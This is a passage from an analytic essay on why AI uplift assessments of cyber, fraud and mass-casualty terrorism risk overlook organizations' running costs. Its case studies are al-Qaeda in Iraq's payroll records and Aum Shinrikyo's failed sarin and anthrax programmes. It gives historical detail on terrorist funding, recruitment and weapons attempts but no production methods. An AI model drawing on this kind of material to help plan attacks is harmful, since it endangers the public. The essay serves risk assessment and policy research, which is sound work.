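If technical work takes 40 percent of a group's budget and becomes ten times cheaper, the group still spends 64 percent of what it spent before. If the work became free, the group would still spend 60 percent. As models improve, further technical savings therefore matter less to the group, and costs outside the intrusion make up more of its remaining spending.

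Meta comes closest to counting those other costs. In the scenario behind its threshold for large-scale fraud, a model runs a scam from start to finish, including moving the money, for "significantly less than the cost of services on the black market". Black-market sellers have to charge enough to cover staff, servers and the risk of arrest, so their prices include many organizational costs, even though Meta does not list them. It is unclear how much less the scam would have to cost. Jackson and colleagues criticize the thresholds in general for relying on words like "significant" and "meaningful" without defining them.

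### Would attackers use the model?

Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) that even an accurate test of a model's capabilities is only part of a risk assessment, which also needs estimates of how often attackers would use those capabilities and how much harm would follow. They suggest that attackers are more likely to adopt AI if it saves money, lets them attack many more victims, is easy to use, or helps them avoid detection.

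Their main example is phishing. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in 2023, even though ChatGPT had been released in November 2022 and language models can write fluent, personal emails at almost no cost. An industry group that tracks phishing saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden fall, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a service that gave away domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing emails is probably not what limits phishing operations. On this reading, access to cheap infrastructure mattered more than being able to generate text cheaply.

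The evidence is suggestive but does not rule out other explanations. Criminals may have been slow to adopt the technology. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also mention the researcher Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. Such scammers would gain little from better writing.

Attackers also use AI much more now than they did then. Jackson and colleagues describe a 2025 case in which one criminal used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organizations, and a Chinese state-sponsored espionage operation in which AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Low adoption is therefore a poor assumption today. However, the cases do not establish what limits phishing, because a state-sponsored group does not pay its own overheads.

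To show how their approach changes an assessment, Lukošiūtė and Swanda put 100 realistic questions to three models that were leading at the time but are now obsolete. The models complied with at least 90 percent of the requests and answered between 33 and 55 percent correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate, although the models might have looked dangerous judged by compliance alone, because the answers sped up familiar techniques without greatly reducing costs or allowing attacks on a much larger scale. They had no questions from the "resource development" category of MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. That category covers acquiring servers, accounts and tools, so their test also missed the kind of cost that they suspected was limiting phishing.

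They recommend adding economic measures to technical tests, and cite a 2024 METR analysis which found that AI did tasks within its ability for about a thirtieth of the cost of human labour. Such measures would improve estimates of *c*, the cost of one attack. They also cite a study of automated phishing which found that the initial cost was fairly large and that organizations targeting many people had the best prospects of profit. If that pattern is common, AI may favour established groups that can spread the initial cost over enough victims, at least until someone sells ready-made tools.

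### Putting the organization into a probability model

Jackson and colleagues propose using a Bayesian network to combine evidence about models with evidence about attackers. Each variable in the network has several possible states, each with a probability, and arrows show which variables affect which others. For phishing, their illustrative variables include how convincing the messages are, how often defences catch them and the "threat-actor profile". Assessors can start with expert estimates and update them as evidence comes in.

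The threat-actor profile is the natural place for organizational costs. Suppose it has two states, "established group" and "loose group", and that assessors want the probability that a randomly chosen group runs a large phishing operation in a given year. With invented numbers, let 20 percent of groups be established. Without AI, an established group has a 30 percent chance of running a large operation and a loose group has a 5 percent chance. The overall probability is

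$$0.2 \times 0.30 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.10$$

If AI doubles the established groups' chance to 60 percent but does nothing for the loose ones, the overall probability rises to 16 percent. If AI also helps some loose groups to organize, so that 30 percent of groups are established, it rises to 21.5 percent. Assessors would find the second effect only if their risk model included an arrow from AI capability to the threat-actor profile.

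Supplying the numbers is harder because, according to Jackson and colleagues, little or no information exists in areas such as AI-enabled cyber incidents. Experts often disagree, and security companies may exaggerate particular threats to help sell their products. The lack of objective data on intolerable risks also makes it hard to check whether a finished network is accurate.

### The distance to harm

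CSIS uses the image of a ladder instead of probabilities. An attacker climbs towards a gate, the point at which a particular kind of harm becomes feasible for them. The rungs are the attacker's resources, including money, personnel, infrastructure and a distribution network as well as expertise and tools. Most attackers start with some of these, and AI can supply some of the others. A model that supplies expertise might bring a well-funded group to the gate but leave a novice with no money far below it.

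Of the approaches discussed here, CSIS's accounts for organizational resources most explicitly. CSIS wants evaluators to identify the attacker's existing resources, the bottleneck that AI weakens, the obstacles that remain, and the specific harm. But it describes a single climb up a ladder, where each rung seems to stay in place once the attacker has it, whereas a group has to keep paying its staff and may lose its safe haven. To describe a sustained campaign, evaluators would also have to ask which rungs the attacker must keep replacing, how often, and whether AI makes replacing them cheaper. CSIS does not quantify the rungs, so its approach works better as a checklist than as a way of estimating risk.

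Kempkey and colleagues use a formula that multiplies the attempt rate, success rate and severity of catastrophic terrorism. Organizational costs can affect all three factors, but they affect the attempt rate most directly, because a group without people, money or a place to work may never attempt an attack. Kempkey and colleagues estimate the chance that AI will increase each factor using the UK intelligence community's verbal scale, where "realistic possibility" means roughly 40 to 50 percent and "likely or probable" means roughly 55 to 75 percent.

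| Use of AI | Attempt rate rises | Success rate rises | Severity rises | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning attacks, near term | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Unlikely | Moderate |
| Planning attacks, future | Likely or probable | Likely or probable | Realistic possibility | Moderate |
| Coordination between groups, near term | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Low |
| Coordination between groups, future | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Realistic possibility | Low |

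The argument that models help attackers plan is that they can answer follow-up questions as a human mentor would, without the risk that the mentor is an informant. Kempkey and colleagues are cautious about how much AI will help in the near term, because motivation and organizational capacity still limit who attempts an attack. They expect more help from future AI agents that can carry out several stages of an attack themselves.

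Their discussion of coordination deals more directly with organization. Iran spent four decades building its network of allied armed groups by providing training, weapons and money. AI might shorten such a process by handling routine communication and logistics and by helping groups find suitable partners. However, it would not remove mistrust, ideological differences or rivalry. Kempkey and colleagues know of no case in which AI has made possible a kind of cooperation between groups that was previously infeasible, so low confidence in AI uplift to coordination seems right.

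All these estimates assume that armed groups get access to sufficiently capable AI. They also concern only the direction of change. "Likely or probable" means the attempt rate will probably rise, whether by one percent or tenfold, so nobody can multiply the entries in the table to estimate harm.

The formula also leaves out how long a group lasts, which affects how many times it can try and how much it can learn from failure. If a group has the same chance *d* of being broken up each month, it will last 1/*d* months on average. If it carries out *N* attacks a month, it will carry out about *N*/*d* in total. Cutting *d* from 10 percent to 5 percent extends its expected life from 10 months to 20 and doubles the expected number of attacks, even if each attack is no cheaper or more likely to succeed. A safe haven lowers *d*, and an AI tool that lets a group manage with fewer people might too,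 since each member could be caught or turn informant.

### Which numbers are missing

| Approach | Where organizational costs enter | What assessors lack data on |
|---|---|---|
| Rodriguez and colleagues | Wages and infrastructure for one intrusion | Real groups' pay and overhead |
| Irregular | Indirectly, through the work of coordination | What a group needs between attacks |
| Lukošiūtė and Swanda | The other bottlenecks that decide whether AI is worth adopting | Attackers' spending and use of AI |
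| Jackson and colleagues | The threat-actor profile | AI-enabled incidents |
| CSIS | Resources the attacker already has | How many groups have which resources, and what upkeep costs |
| Kempkey and colleagues | Mainly the attempt rate | The size of any change |

Some of these gaps exist because neither security companies nor AI developers learn much about what a group does between attacks. Security companies learn about attacks from the victims who hire them, so they can describe an intrusion in detail without knowing what the intruders earned or who paid their expenses. AI developers see what attackers type into the developers' own models, but as Lukošiūtė and Swanda point out, they may see less if attackers switch to downloadable models that they run themselves. To study a group between attacks, researchers mostly need its financial records, pay lists and internal messages, which tend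 to become available only after a raid, a leak or a trial.

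## Al-Qaeda in Iraq's payroll records

Al-Qaeda in Iraq (AQI), which later became the Islamic State, lost two sets of financial records in early 2007. In January, a US Marine patrol found nine AQI documents in a ditch in western Anbar, a large, mostly Sunni province. In March, Iraqi tribal fighters raided a house near Ramadi, the provincial capital, and seized a computer containing about 1,200 AQI files. RAND's *An economic analysis of the financial records of al-Qa'ida in Iraq* (2010) uses both finds.

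The computer held the accounts of AQI's provincial administration from June 2005 to autumn 2006, when the group was at its strongest. The papers from the ditch came from only one of AQI's six sectors in Anbar and covered the last months of 2006. The figures for income and spending therefore describe the provincial administration, while most of what RAND learned about pay and deaths comes from one thinly populated sector.

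### Income, spending and the tribes

From June 2005 to May 2006 the provincial administration took in nearly $4.5 million, or about $373,000 a month. Just over half came from selling goods that RAND believes were stolen, such as generators, construction equipment and electrical cable. The sectors sent the province another 21 percent from money they had raised themselves. Car sales brought in a little over 10 percent, as did "spoils", the property of people whom AQI's religious officials had declared apostates. Donations made up only 5 percent. Over the following months income rose to about $860,000 a month, nearly all of it from spoils and sales.

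The administration sent 56 percent of its spending to the sectors, whose units carried out the attacks. Another 11 percent went to administration, 10 percent to the province's own military units and purchases, and 9 percent to a "general treasury". Only 5 percent went to payrolls and medical care, but this figure understates AQI's wage bill because the sectors had their own payrolls.

The administrator kept between $25,000 and $250,000 in cash, about two weeks' worth of funds, and often sent out large sums on the day they arrived. Over the whole period, the administrator also sent a net $390,000 to the general treasury, which RAND thinks may have served AQI's leaders elsewhere or al-Qaeda abroad. So the group was not necessarily short of money, even though it spent its income quickly. If more cash would have produced more attacks in Anbar, the leaders gave up some attacks there for something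 they valued more.

AQI lost Anbar soon after its income had more than doubled. Its thefts had cut into local tribes' own smuggling and highway robbery, and it had murdered tribal leaders who resisted. In September 2006, 17 sheikhs formed an alliance against it, the Anbar Awakening, and the Iraqi government gave them official powers and command of troops. More US forces arrived, and the tribes around Ramadi recruited 4,500 policemen. By the spring of 2007, attacks on coalition forces in the province had fallen from 300–400 a week to almost none.

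RAND thinks the looting that raised AQI's income probably helped to unite the tribes against it. If so, AQI lost its safe haven partly because of how it raised the money to pay its members. The money available may have limited how often AQI attacked in a given week, but AQI could not regain the territory by spending more.

### Pay and the risk of death

AQI paid an unmarried member 60,000 Iraqi dinars a month, about $41, and added about $20 for each dependant. Rank and skill did not affect pay, and administrators deducted whatever a member earned from another job. The table compares members with other people in Anbar, using a 2007 income survey adjusted to 2006 prices.

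| | AQI members | Anbar population |
|---|---|---|
| Average household income per year | $1,331 | $6,177 |
| Average income per household member per year | $351 | $873 |
| Violent deaths per 1,000 men per year | 173 | 3.6 at most |

RAND concludes that money was not a main reason for joining. It acknowledges that members may have kept some of what they stole, and that they may have lacked the skills to earn an average income elsewhere. It answers the second objection by saying that even poorer residents of Anbar earned more than AQI members. This is clearly true of whole households, but the difference nearly disappears per person. In a 2004 survey, adjusted for inflation, a household at the 25th percentile of income had about $30 a month per person, compared with an average of $29 for AQI households. AQI's pay may not have been much worse than what a man from a poor family could earn elsewhere.

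The western sector's administrators listed 87 of 251 members as dead. RAND assumed that these deaths occurred over the two years since AQI had taken its name in October 2004. That gives an annual death rate of about 17 percent, 48 times RAND's highest estimate for men in Anbar aged 18 to 48. The true rate would be higher because some of the 251 must have joined later and so had less time to be killed, but it would be lower if the administrators had left survivors who quit off the list. Between 23 and 30 percent of the members still alive were in detention.

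At that death rate, a sector of 100 members needed about 17 recruits a year just to replace the dead. It had to pay these recruits while still paying the families of the men they replaced, because AQI promised to keep supporting the families of dead and imprisoned members. These families received two thirds of the western sector's personnel budget, twice as much as active members did. In the campaign model's terms, each loss reduced the number of trained people without reducing overhead.

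The payments worked as a kind of life insurance, which other families in Anbar did not have. Even so, RAND calculates that an average member who fully trusted the promise of payment gave up 57 percent of the income per household member he could have expected over a civilian working life.

### One more attack for every $2,700

RAND matched the ledgers with a US military database of attacks in Anbar to test whether more money was associated with more attacks. For each sector and week, it compared the number of attacks with the money the provincial administrator had sent to that sector in the same week and in each of the four weeks before. It controlled for lasting differences between sectors, gradual trends within each sector, and province-wide events in any five-week period.

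An extra $1,000 went with 0.100 more attacks in the week of the transfer, and with 0.083, 0.084, 0.037 and 0.062 more in the four weeks after it. The number of extra dollars per extra attack is therefore

$$\frac{1000}{0.100+0.083+0.084+0.037+0.062} \approx 2732$$

This marginal association describes how the number of attacks differed when transfers were somewhat higher or lower, not the price of an attack. Many attacks would have happened without the extra money, and the extra money may not have caused the others, because administrators may have sent more to places where they expected fighting. They did increase funding to the Ramadi sector when the Awakening attacked them there.

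The estimate is also fragile. When RAND controlled for events particular to each sector in each five-week period, the estimated cost rose to $15,151 per attack and the link between money and attacks was no longer statistically significant. RAND does not think this overturns its main result, because the added variables could be proxies for spending. That is reasonable, but the evidence that money determined how often attacks occurred is still only moderate.

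Most of the other known problems make the $2,700 figure too low. RAND counted every attack in the database as AQI's, although a separate analysis linked only somewhat more than half of them to AQI's own claims. RAND also left out the money that sectors raised themselves. The western sector received only a third of its funds from the province. If that was typical, and local spending rose in proportion to transfers, each additional attack was associated with about $8,200 of spending. However, the database probably missed many attacks on civilians and Iraqi forces, which would make the figure too high.

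Even $2,700 is far more than the cost of materials. RAND cites estimates of $25 to $30 for a roadside bomb and $150 for a suicide bombing. The sectors also had to scout targets, rent safe houses, run vehicles, treat the wounded and pay members and their families. To attack more often, they might have had to add people or whole new units.

RAND describes the $2,700 as including a share of AQI's overhead. But the estimate captures only what rises and falls with transfers, so it excludes fixed costs. It includes overhead only to the extent that the sectors spent part of any extra money on wages, rent or new members.

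The materials for a roadside bomb cost $30, about one percent of $2,700, so making them free would have changed little. Planning faster or needing fewer skilled people might have saved more, but the ledgers do not list those costs separately.

### The larger rosters of 2005 to 2010

*Foundations of the Islamic State* (Johnston, Shapiro and colleagues, 2016) follows the group to 2010 using more than 140 declassified documents. It uses data on 9,271 salary payments from several parts of Iraq, and what appear to be nearly complete personnel records for late 2007 and early 2009 from Ninewa, the northern province that includes Mosul. The Ninewa records cover 1,149 active members and 1,159 whom coalition and Iraqi forces had killed or captured, so losses there, as in western Anbar, were about as large as the remaining force.

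The group consistently spent more of its revenue on payroll than on anything else. Johnston and colleagues think the leaders kept wages low on purpose. Plenty of men were willing to join, and low pay helped to attract believers and put off opportunists. Even with this filter, the leaders struggled to trust their members. The group missed or delayed salary payments when it was under great pressure.

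The group continued to offer support to the families of its dead. In a January 2007 document, its media wing listed this support among the services that its newly declared state would provide. The group also seems to have kept basing pay on family size. Johnston and colleagues cite evidence broadcast by the BBC in 2015 that the Islamic State paid a local fighter $65 a month, plus $43 for a wife and $22 for each child. Other reports gave salaries of $400 to $1,000. Johnston and colleagues could not determine which figures were right, but they found the lower ones more consistent with the group's past.

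Administrators seem to have been harder to find than fighters. By 2008 the group had divided Iraq into sectors on paper, but about 30 percent of them lacked the administrative staff the plan called for. Turnover was high, and leaders often moved people between military units and office jobs to fill gaps. For attacks abroad, trained people may have been the scarcer resource. In RAND's *Declassified Documents Provide Insight into Origins of the Islamic State* (2016), Benjamin Bahney, who worked on both studies, suggested that opponents target training camps and the flow of skilled fighters returning home, as well as the group's revenue and cash.

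These records are incomplete and not fully representative. Johnston and colleagues point out that analysts cannot tell whether a document reflects the whole group or only the faction that produced it unless they know how common that type of document was. Wages and losses in a war against the US army are also a poor guide to what a small cell elsewhere would face.

### Why would a secret group keep accounts?

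A clandestine group takes a serious risk by writing down its members' wages and deaths. Jacob Shapiro, who co-wrote the 2016 study, offers an explanation in *Terrorist Organizations' Vulnerabilities and Inefficiencies*. Leaders cannot raise and deliver all the money themselves, so they rely on middlemen. Economists call this a principal–agent relationship, in which a principal (here the leader) delegates work to an agent who may have different goals and whom the principal cannot fully observe. Only the middlemen know how much they collected, how much they passed on and how much they care about the cause compared with money.

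Shapiro expects middlemen to be less committed than fighters on average, because their work is safer and so demands less devotion. In a sample of 366 participants in al-Qaeda and related groups, three years of arrests and killings had put 33 financiers and logisticians out of action by the end of 2003, but only one of them had died. About 40 percent of captured local operational leaders were sentenced to death or life in prison, compared with 8 percent of captured support staff.

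One objection is that skilled middlemen could earn more elsewhere, so their willingness to join suggests greater commitment. Shapiro answers that middlemen in some conflicts live very well, which devoted people would presumably refuse to do. This answer fits AQI less well because its official pay did not rise with rank, although its middlemen may have taken more than they were officially paid.

Leaders who suspect theft face a trade-off between security and financial efficiency. They can send extra money and accept that some will disappear, or they can audit their agents, pay them by results, punish cheats, or encourage ties between members that discourage cheating. Audits and payment by results require records and messages, which an enemy can capture. A punished agent may inform on the group, and when members have closer ties, one arrest can expose more of them.

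In February 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, scolded a cell in Yemen by e-mail for sending vague, undated accounts of how it had spent $22,301. Salaries had taken 45 percent of the money, although al-Zawahiri had told the cell that his side had been on half pay for five months. He also asked why a guesthouse with one guest had cost $1,573. Shapiro quotes the e-mail in an academic book, which shows that messages sent to supervise a cell can leak to outsiders.

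In *The Terrorist's Dilemma* (2013), Shapiro also describes a trade-off between security and control over violence. Leaders who want members to attack some targets and spare others have to give orders, check what happened and discipline those who disobey, and each contact may give someone away. If leaders minimize contact, members may choose targets that harm the cause. In a review of the book, Marone (2014) lists four conditions that determine how hard these trade-offs are: how far members' aims differ from their leaders', how selective the violence has to be, how unsure members are about which attacks will help, and how much pressure the government applies.

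AQI's problems in Anbar fit this account. RAND notes that a sector too eager to kidnap and extort could alienate people whose tolerance the whole group needed. Close supervision might have prevented that, but it would have required even more records. Johnston and colleagues argue that the records that helped the group run territory became a weakness once a capable army could enter it.

Captured files could exaggerate how bureaucratic such groups are, since a group that wrote nothing down leaves no files to capture. Shapiro partly addressed this problem by reading 108 memoirs by members of 40 groups, and Marone reports that Shapiro found paperwork and bureaucracy in many of them.

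### What could AI have changed?

None of these studies considers AI, so any claim about how it might affect a group like AQI is an inference. Boko Haram, a current insurgency that uses AI, can provide more direct evidence.

Bookkeeping is the task most likely to benefit from AI. A language model could turn receipts and messages into ledgers, translate reports between foreign and Iraqi members, and flag oddities like those al-Zawahiri found by reading the accounts himself. This might have eased a shortage of staff, since the group could not fill the offices of 30 percent of its sectors. The financial savings would have been modest, because administration took 11 percent of provincial spending and some of that presumably paid for things other than clerical work.

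It is less clear that AI would loosen the trade-off between security and efficiency. If AI replaced some clerks, fewer people could reveal the accounts. But an AI auditor would still need records, as a human one does, and it could not detect unrecorded cash that a courier kept. AI would also help whoever captured the files. Johnston and colleagues say that getting the most out of seized documents takes intelligence analysts, social scientists, translators and soldiers working together, and a model could now do part of that work.

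Between 1976 and 1979 the Provisional IRA, the main Irish republican armed group, moved its military operations to small cells and set up an internal security squad. These changes made it more secure and more efficient without losing it much control. Shapiro attributes this to "new organizational technology" and considers such innovations rare, but Marone asks whether the trade-offs are less rigid than Shapiro maintains. AI might turn out to be another such innovation.

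AI would probably have done much less about AQI's larger problems. The group's income depended on armed men who could steal cars and generators in Anbar and get away with it. Better propaganda might have brought in more recruits, but willing men were already plentiful, and the leaders' problem was knowing whom to trust. A model could not have replaced the fighters who died each year or held Ramadi against the tribes and the US army.

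Online fraud might have helped AQI indirectly. If it had been able to take money from strangers abroad, it would have had less need to rob its neighbours. That might have given the tribes one less reason to turn on it, though they would still have had the murders of their leaders as a reason.

Uplift trials would probably miss any gain in bookkeeping. Assessors could easily test a model's accounting and translation, but the results would look the same for an insurgent group as for any small business.

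## Aum Shinrikyo's weapons programme

Al-Qaeda in Iraq could attack cheaply and had plenty of willing men, but it lost the territory it worked from. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had nearly the opposite problem. By the early 1990s it had money, recruits, land, laboratories and legal protection, yet most of its attempts to make and use chemical and biological weapons failed. In the earlier formula, its chance *q* of assembling people, premises and supplies was high, but its chance *s* of completing the technical work was low. If technical advice from AI could greatly increase any group's chance of success, it should do so for a group like Aum.

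The fullest account is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. It draws mainly on interviews and correspondence with former members, some of them on death row. The team could not record the prison interviews, which lasted an hour at most. Seiichi Endo, who ran the biological work, declined to take part, so the evidence on the biological programme is thinner than on the chemical one.

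### Recruits who brought money with them

Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist, opened a yoga school in Tokyo in 1984 and turned it into a religion that prophesied the end of the world. It had about 1,300 members in July 1987 and 4,000 at the end of 1989. Those who became monks and nuns cut off their families and gave the sect everything they owned. Their number grew from three at the end of 1986 to 390 at the end of 1989.

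While AQI had to pay its recruits, and often their widows, Aum's recruits brought in money. *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1995 staff statement from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, cites a Japanese government estimate that the sect had more than 100 billion yen (about $1 billion) in assets. Much of this came from members' savings and homes. Aum also ran computer shops and noodle restaurants, sold bottles of Asahara's bathwater for $20, and charged $10,000 a month to rent headgear that supposedly matched the wearer's brain waves to his.

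The sect looked for scientists, soldiers and police officers, and its "ministry" of science and technology reportedly had over 300 members. Its best chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, had a master's degree. The Senate staff repeat a report that he joined because Aum had better laboratories than his university. Danzig and colleagues describe him as looking for an explanation of his mystical experiences, and say he escaped from his parents' house to join and then spent a year on religious practice. If their account is right, Aum recruited him through its religion, and money alone might not have attracted him.

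Very few of these people knowingly worked on weapons. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the Danzig study, puts the sect's Japanese membership at about 10,000 in 1995 and says that roughly a dozen members of the inner circle personally carried out its crimes. Other members staffed the production sites, often without knowing what they were helping to make. So *L*, the number of people both able and trusted to do the work, was tiny even though the sect recruited easily.

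### A legal safe haven

In April 1989 Aum applied to the Tokyo government for religious corporation status, which brought tax advantages and legal protection against state interference. Officials at first refused because parents had complained about the sect's treatment of their children. Members then confronted officials, demonstrated and threatened to sue the governor, and the government granted the status in August.

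By then the sect had killed to protect its reputation. A follower drowned during religious training in September 1988, while Aum was preparing its application, and the leaders secretly burned the body. A friend who had witnessed the death later wanted to leave, so they had him strangled. In November 1989 they murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer acting for members' families, along with his wife and their one-year-old son. Relatives found an Aum badge in the home, but the police did little. Several leaders were now accomplices, which made it hard for any of them to back out.

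The sect even made money from its legal protection. According to the Senate staff, it threatened to move into towns that did not want it, and one community apparently paid $9.2 million to make it leave.

The police did not leave Aum entirely alone, however. In October 1990 they arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police knew nothing about the weapons, but the sect expected a raid and dismantled its equipment. In 1993 neighbours of an Aum building in Tokyo complained about a stench, the police asked questions, and Aum had to move its biological work to the countryside. Danzig and colleagues conclude that police pressure badly disrupted the leaders but did not deter them. "Paranoia is an important disruptive factor," Danzig said at the study's launch, according to GSN's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

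Aum kept its legal status until after the Tokyo subway attack. A court dissolved the corporation in October 1995. According to *The Dissolution of Aum Shinri Kyô as a Religious Corporation* (Madden, 1997), the court found that Aum had departed from its religious purpose and endangered the public by setting up a sarin factory. *Living in a Post-Aum World* (Kisala, 1996) describes how parliament then tightened the law, introducing national certification for groups active in more than one prefecture and wider powers to question them. Some religious critics thought the changes would do more to control ordinary religious bodies than to stop another Aum.

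### Five years of attacks

Aum turned to mass killing after a humiliating defeat in the February 1990 parliamentary election, on which it spent about $7 million without winning a seat. Asahara himself got 1,783 votes. That spring his followers began trying to make a bacterial toxin, and they sprayed large quantities of liquid from trucks at targets that included the parliament, the Imperial Palace and two US naval bases. Nobody fell ill, and nobody outside the sect noticed. An attempt with anthrax in 1993 also failed.

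Bleek thinks several problems were each enough to cause these failures, so Aum would still have failed if it had solved only one of them. He also thinks Aum's own bungling mattered about as much as the inherent difficulty of the work.

The chemical programme went further. Tsuchiya made a small amount of the nerve agent sarin in the summer of 1993, and his superiors soon demanded 70 tonnes. About 100 members worked on a factory that the United Nations later valued at $30 million, or roughly 3 percent of the sect's estimated assets. The factory never produced sarin, so the sect relied on what a few people could make in a laboratory.

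In June 1994 Aum released sarin in Matsumoto to kill judges who were about to rule on a case against it. The judges survived, but eight other people died. The police focused on a local resident who had weedkiller at home. After a newspaper reported traces of sarin near Aum's base in January 1995, the sect destroyed its stock and hid its equipment. When the leaders learned in March that a raid was coming, they had a new, weaker batch made quickly and released it on the Tokyo subway on March 20. Thirteen people died. The official count of more than 6,000 injured includes nearly everyone who sought compensation, but Danzig and colleagues believe several hundred suffered serious physical harm.

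Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor and one of the attackers, listed 12 chemical attacks between November 1993 and May 1995, only three of which killed anyone.

### What would an AI adviser have corrected?

Danzig and colleagues found that Aum had ample money and little difficulty getting information or most materials. Its leaders lacked practical skill, and they mismanaged what skill they had.

Part of the trouble was a lack of tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing a task and cannot fully write down. Endo had trained to work with viruses and left graduate school early, but Asahara put him in charge of growing bacteria. Danzig and colleagues compare the necessary skill to a sport or a foreign language, which nobody masters from books alone. Tsuchiya's chemistry depended less on such practice, and he taught himself a good deal from published work. An AI adviser could have answered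 Endo's questions and explained more than his books did, but he would still have had to practise.

AI might have helped the group more by correcting its overconfidence. Two former leaders said that the group knew its anthrax was a harmless vaccine strain and believed that Endo could make it deadly. A competent adviser might have told them that he couldn't. If they had listened, they would have wasted less time on biology.

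Secrecy made the shortage of skill worse, because Aum's leaders chose from the believers they trusted instead of advertising for a bacteriologist as a government could. They also had nobody to consult when an attack failed. Endo blamed the sprayers, others blamed the bacteria, and the argument was never settled. AI would probably have made the most difference here, because it could have offered a second opinion without adding a person who might talk to the police. Kempkey and colleagues see the same attraction for attackers in general. But the sect would have had to run the model itself or risk exposure by the developer.

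The sect's haste is harder to attribute to a lack of knowledge. When a European company said a piece of equipment would take two months, Asahara told his followers to build their own, and it kept breaking down. The managers of the sarin factory had never run a project of that size. An AI could have drawn up a realistic schedule, but Asahara set the deadlines, and Nakagawa said that the sect's activities followed Asahara's moods. Better advice also could not have given the sect more time in March 1995, when it was rushing to act before the police did.

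Asahara valued loyalty over skill. Endo owed his high rank largely to his religious standing and his fundraising, and he kept his programme despite repeated failures. Tsuchiya was the better scientist but had almost no influence. In December 1993 a member named Kazuyoshi Takizawa warned that a truck built to spread sarin would catch fire. His superior, Hideo Murai, overruled him. The truck caught fire during the attack, and one of the attackers nearly died of poisoning. An AI that gave the same warning might not have changed Murai's mind either. This is a guess, but he might have given more weight to an AI than to a subordinate, since the AI would not have been competing for rank.

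Members also had reason to fear giving Asahara bad news. Leaders often exaggerated the progress of their projects to please him, according to GSN. Others had seen how he treated doubters. When Nakagawa became depressed after the Sakamoto murders, Asahara had him locked for a month in a cell barely long enough to lie down in, with recorded sermons playing day and night. An AI adviser would have had only the information its users gave it. If Endo had described his results to it as favourably as he described them to Asahara, its advice would have been no more reliable than his reports. A model that tended to agree with its users could have made the exaggeration worse.

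### Would Aum have killed many more people with AI?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that AI could give small groups expertise once confined to a few specialists, and so let terrorists do far more damage. Aum seems an ideal candidate for such help, because it had already paid for nearly everything else and its members were willing to die or go to prison.

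Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) supports a more sceptical view. She studied state weapons programmes as well as Aum and argued that expertise is hard to pass on through documents. People build it by working together over long periods, and it depends on managers who keep teams stable and let them share what they learn. Secrecy and interference from above damage this process, even in programmes with large budgets. The book predates today's AI models, but if she is right, a model that supplied only the written part of the knowledge would have left Aum with much the same problems.

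Some recent evidence fits the idea that people carry skills with them when they move. Kempkey and colleagues argue that fighters bring home practical knowledge from war zones that open sources and AI cannot supply, such as how to use a weapon while an enemy is trying to stop them. They cite the growth in drone attacks by Mexican cartels, from five in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and reports that cartel members joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly drones. But the attacks multiplied before those reports appeared, so the training may not explain the rise.

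The sceptical view is persuasive about Aum's biology, especially because models from mid-2025 gave novices no significant help with a core set of laboratory tasks. It is less persuasive about the chemistry, which was managed just as badly. The sect still killed people because one capable chemist made up for much of the bad management. Nakagawa believed that mass production was only a few years away. Danzig and colleagues do not endorse his estimate outright, but they stress that the sect kept returning to its projects and improving them, and that terrorists need time for trial and error. An AI that shortened the trial and error could have mattered a great deal to a group facing an imminent police raid, even if it did nothing for the group's management.

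So a technical uplift assessment would have been a reasonable guide to the danger from Aum, and a much better one than for AQI. But it would have had to test people like Aum's members, who were neither isolated novices nor a well-run team of experts, and who would have applied good advice poorly.

### Is one success enough?

The number of attacks per month matters little to a group that needs only one success. A group that wants to start a pandemic, for example, could spend all its money and lose every member in one attempt and still achieve its goal. This is a serious objection to worrying about organizational costs at all.

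The objection is correct about the goal, but a group that needs one success may still need many attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance *s* of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

$$1-(1-s)^n$$

With *s* at 2 percent, a group that makes five attempts has about a 10 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Doubling *s* to 4 percent raises this to about 18 percent, and so does operating long enough to make ten attempts at 2 percent. When *s* is small, doubling it has about the same effect as doubling the number of attempts. Real attempts are not independent, since a group may learn from its failures or attract the police, but in either case it matters whether the group can keep going.

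Preparing even a single attack can also take years and a large staff. Aum began its biological work in the spring of 1990 and did not carry out a mass killing until June 1994. During those four years it had to house its members, hide its work and avoid conflict with the authorities. Its organizational costs came before its first success, whereas an insurgent group's costs mostly come between attacks.

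This reply may apply less well to groups more competent than Aum. Danzig and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a bomb-maker needs days, a chemist weeks and a biologist months to make a weapon. A competent team might therefore need far less support than Aum did, and AI could make more groups competent. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) notes that several senior American figures once predicted a mass-casualty attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. They were wrong, but that offers only limited reassurance because nobody had access to capable AI at the time.

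### The 2001 anthrax letters

The anthrax letters are a harder test of the reply, because the FBI concluded that one man sent them. In September and October 2001, news organizations and two US senators received letters containing anthrax spores. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Bleek counts this case and Aum's as the only known non-state efforts, at the time of writing, to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon. If the FBI was right, one man succeeded twice in about three weeks at what Aum had failed to do with thousands of members.

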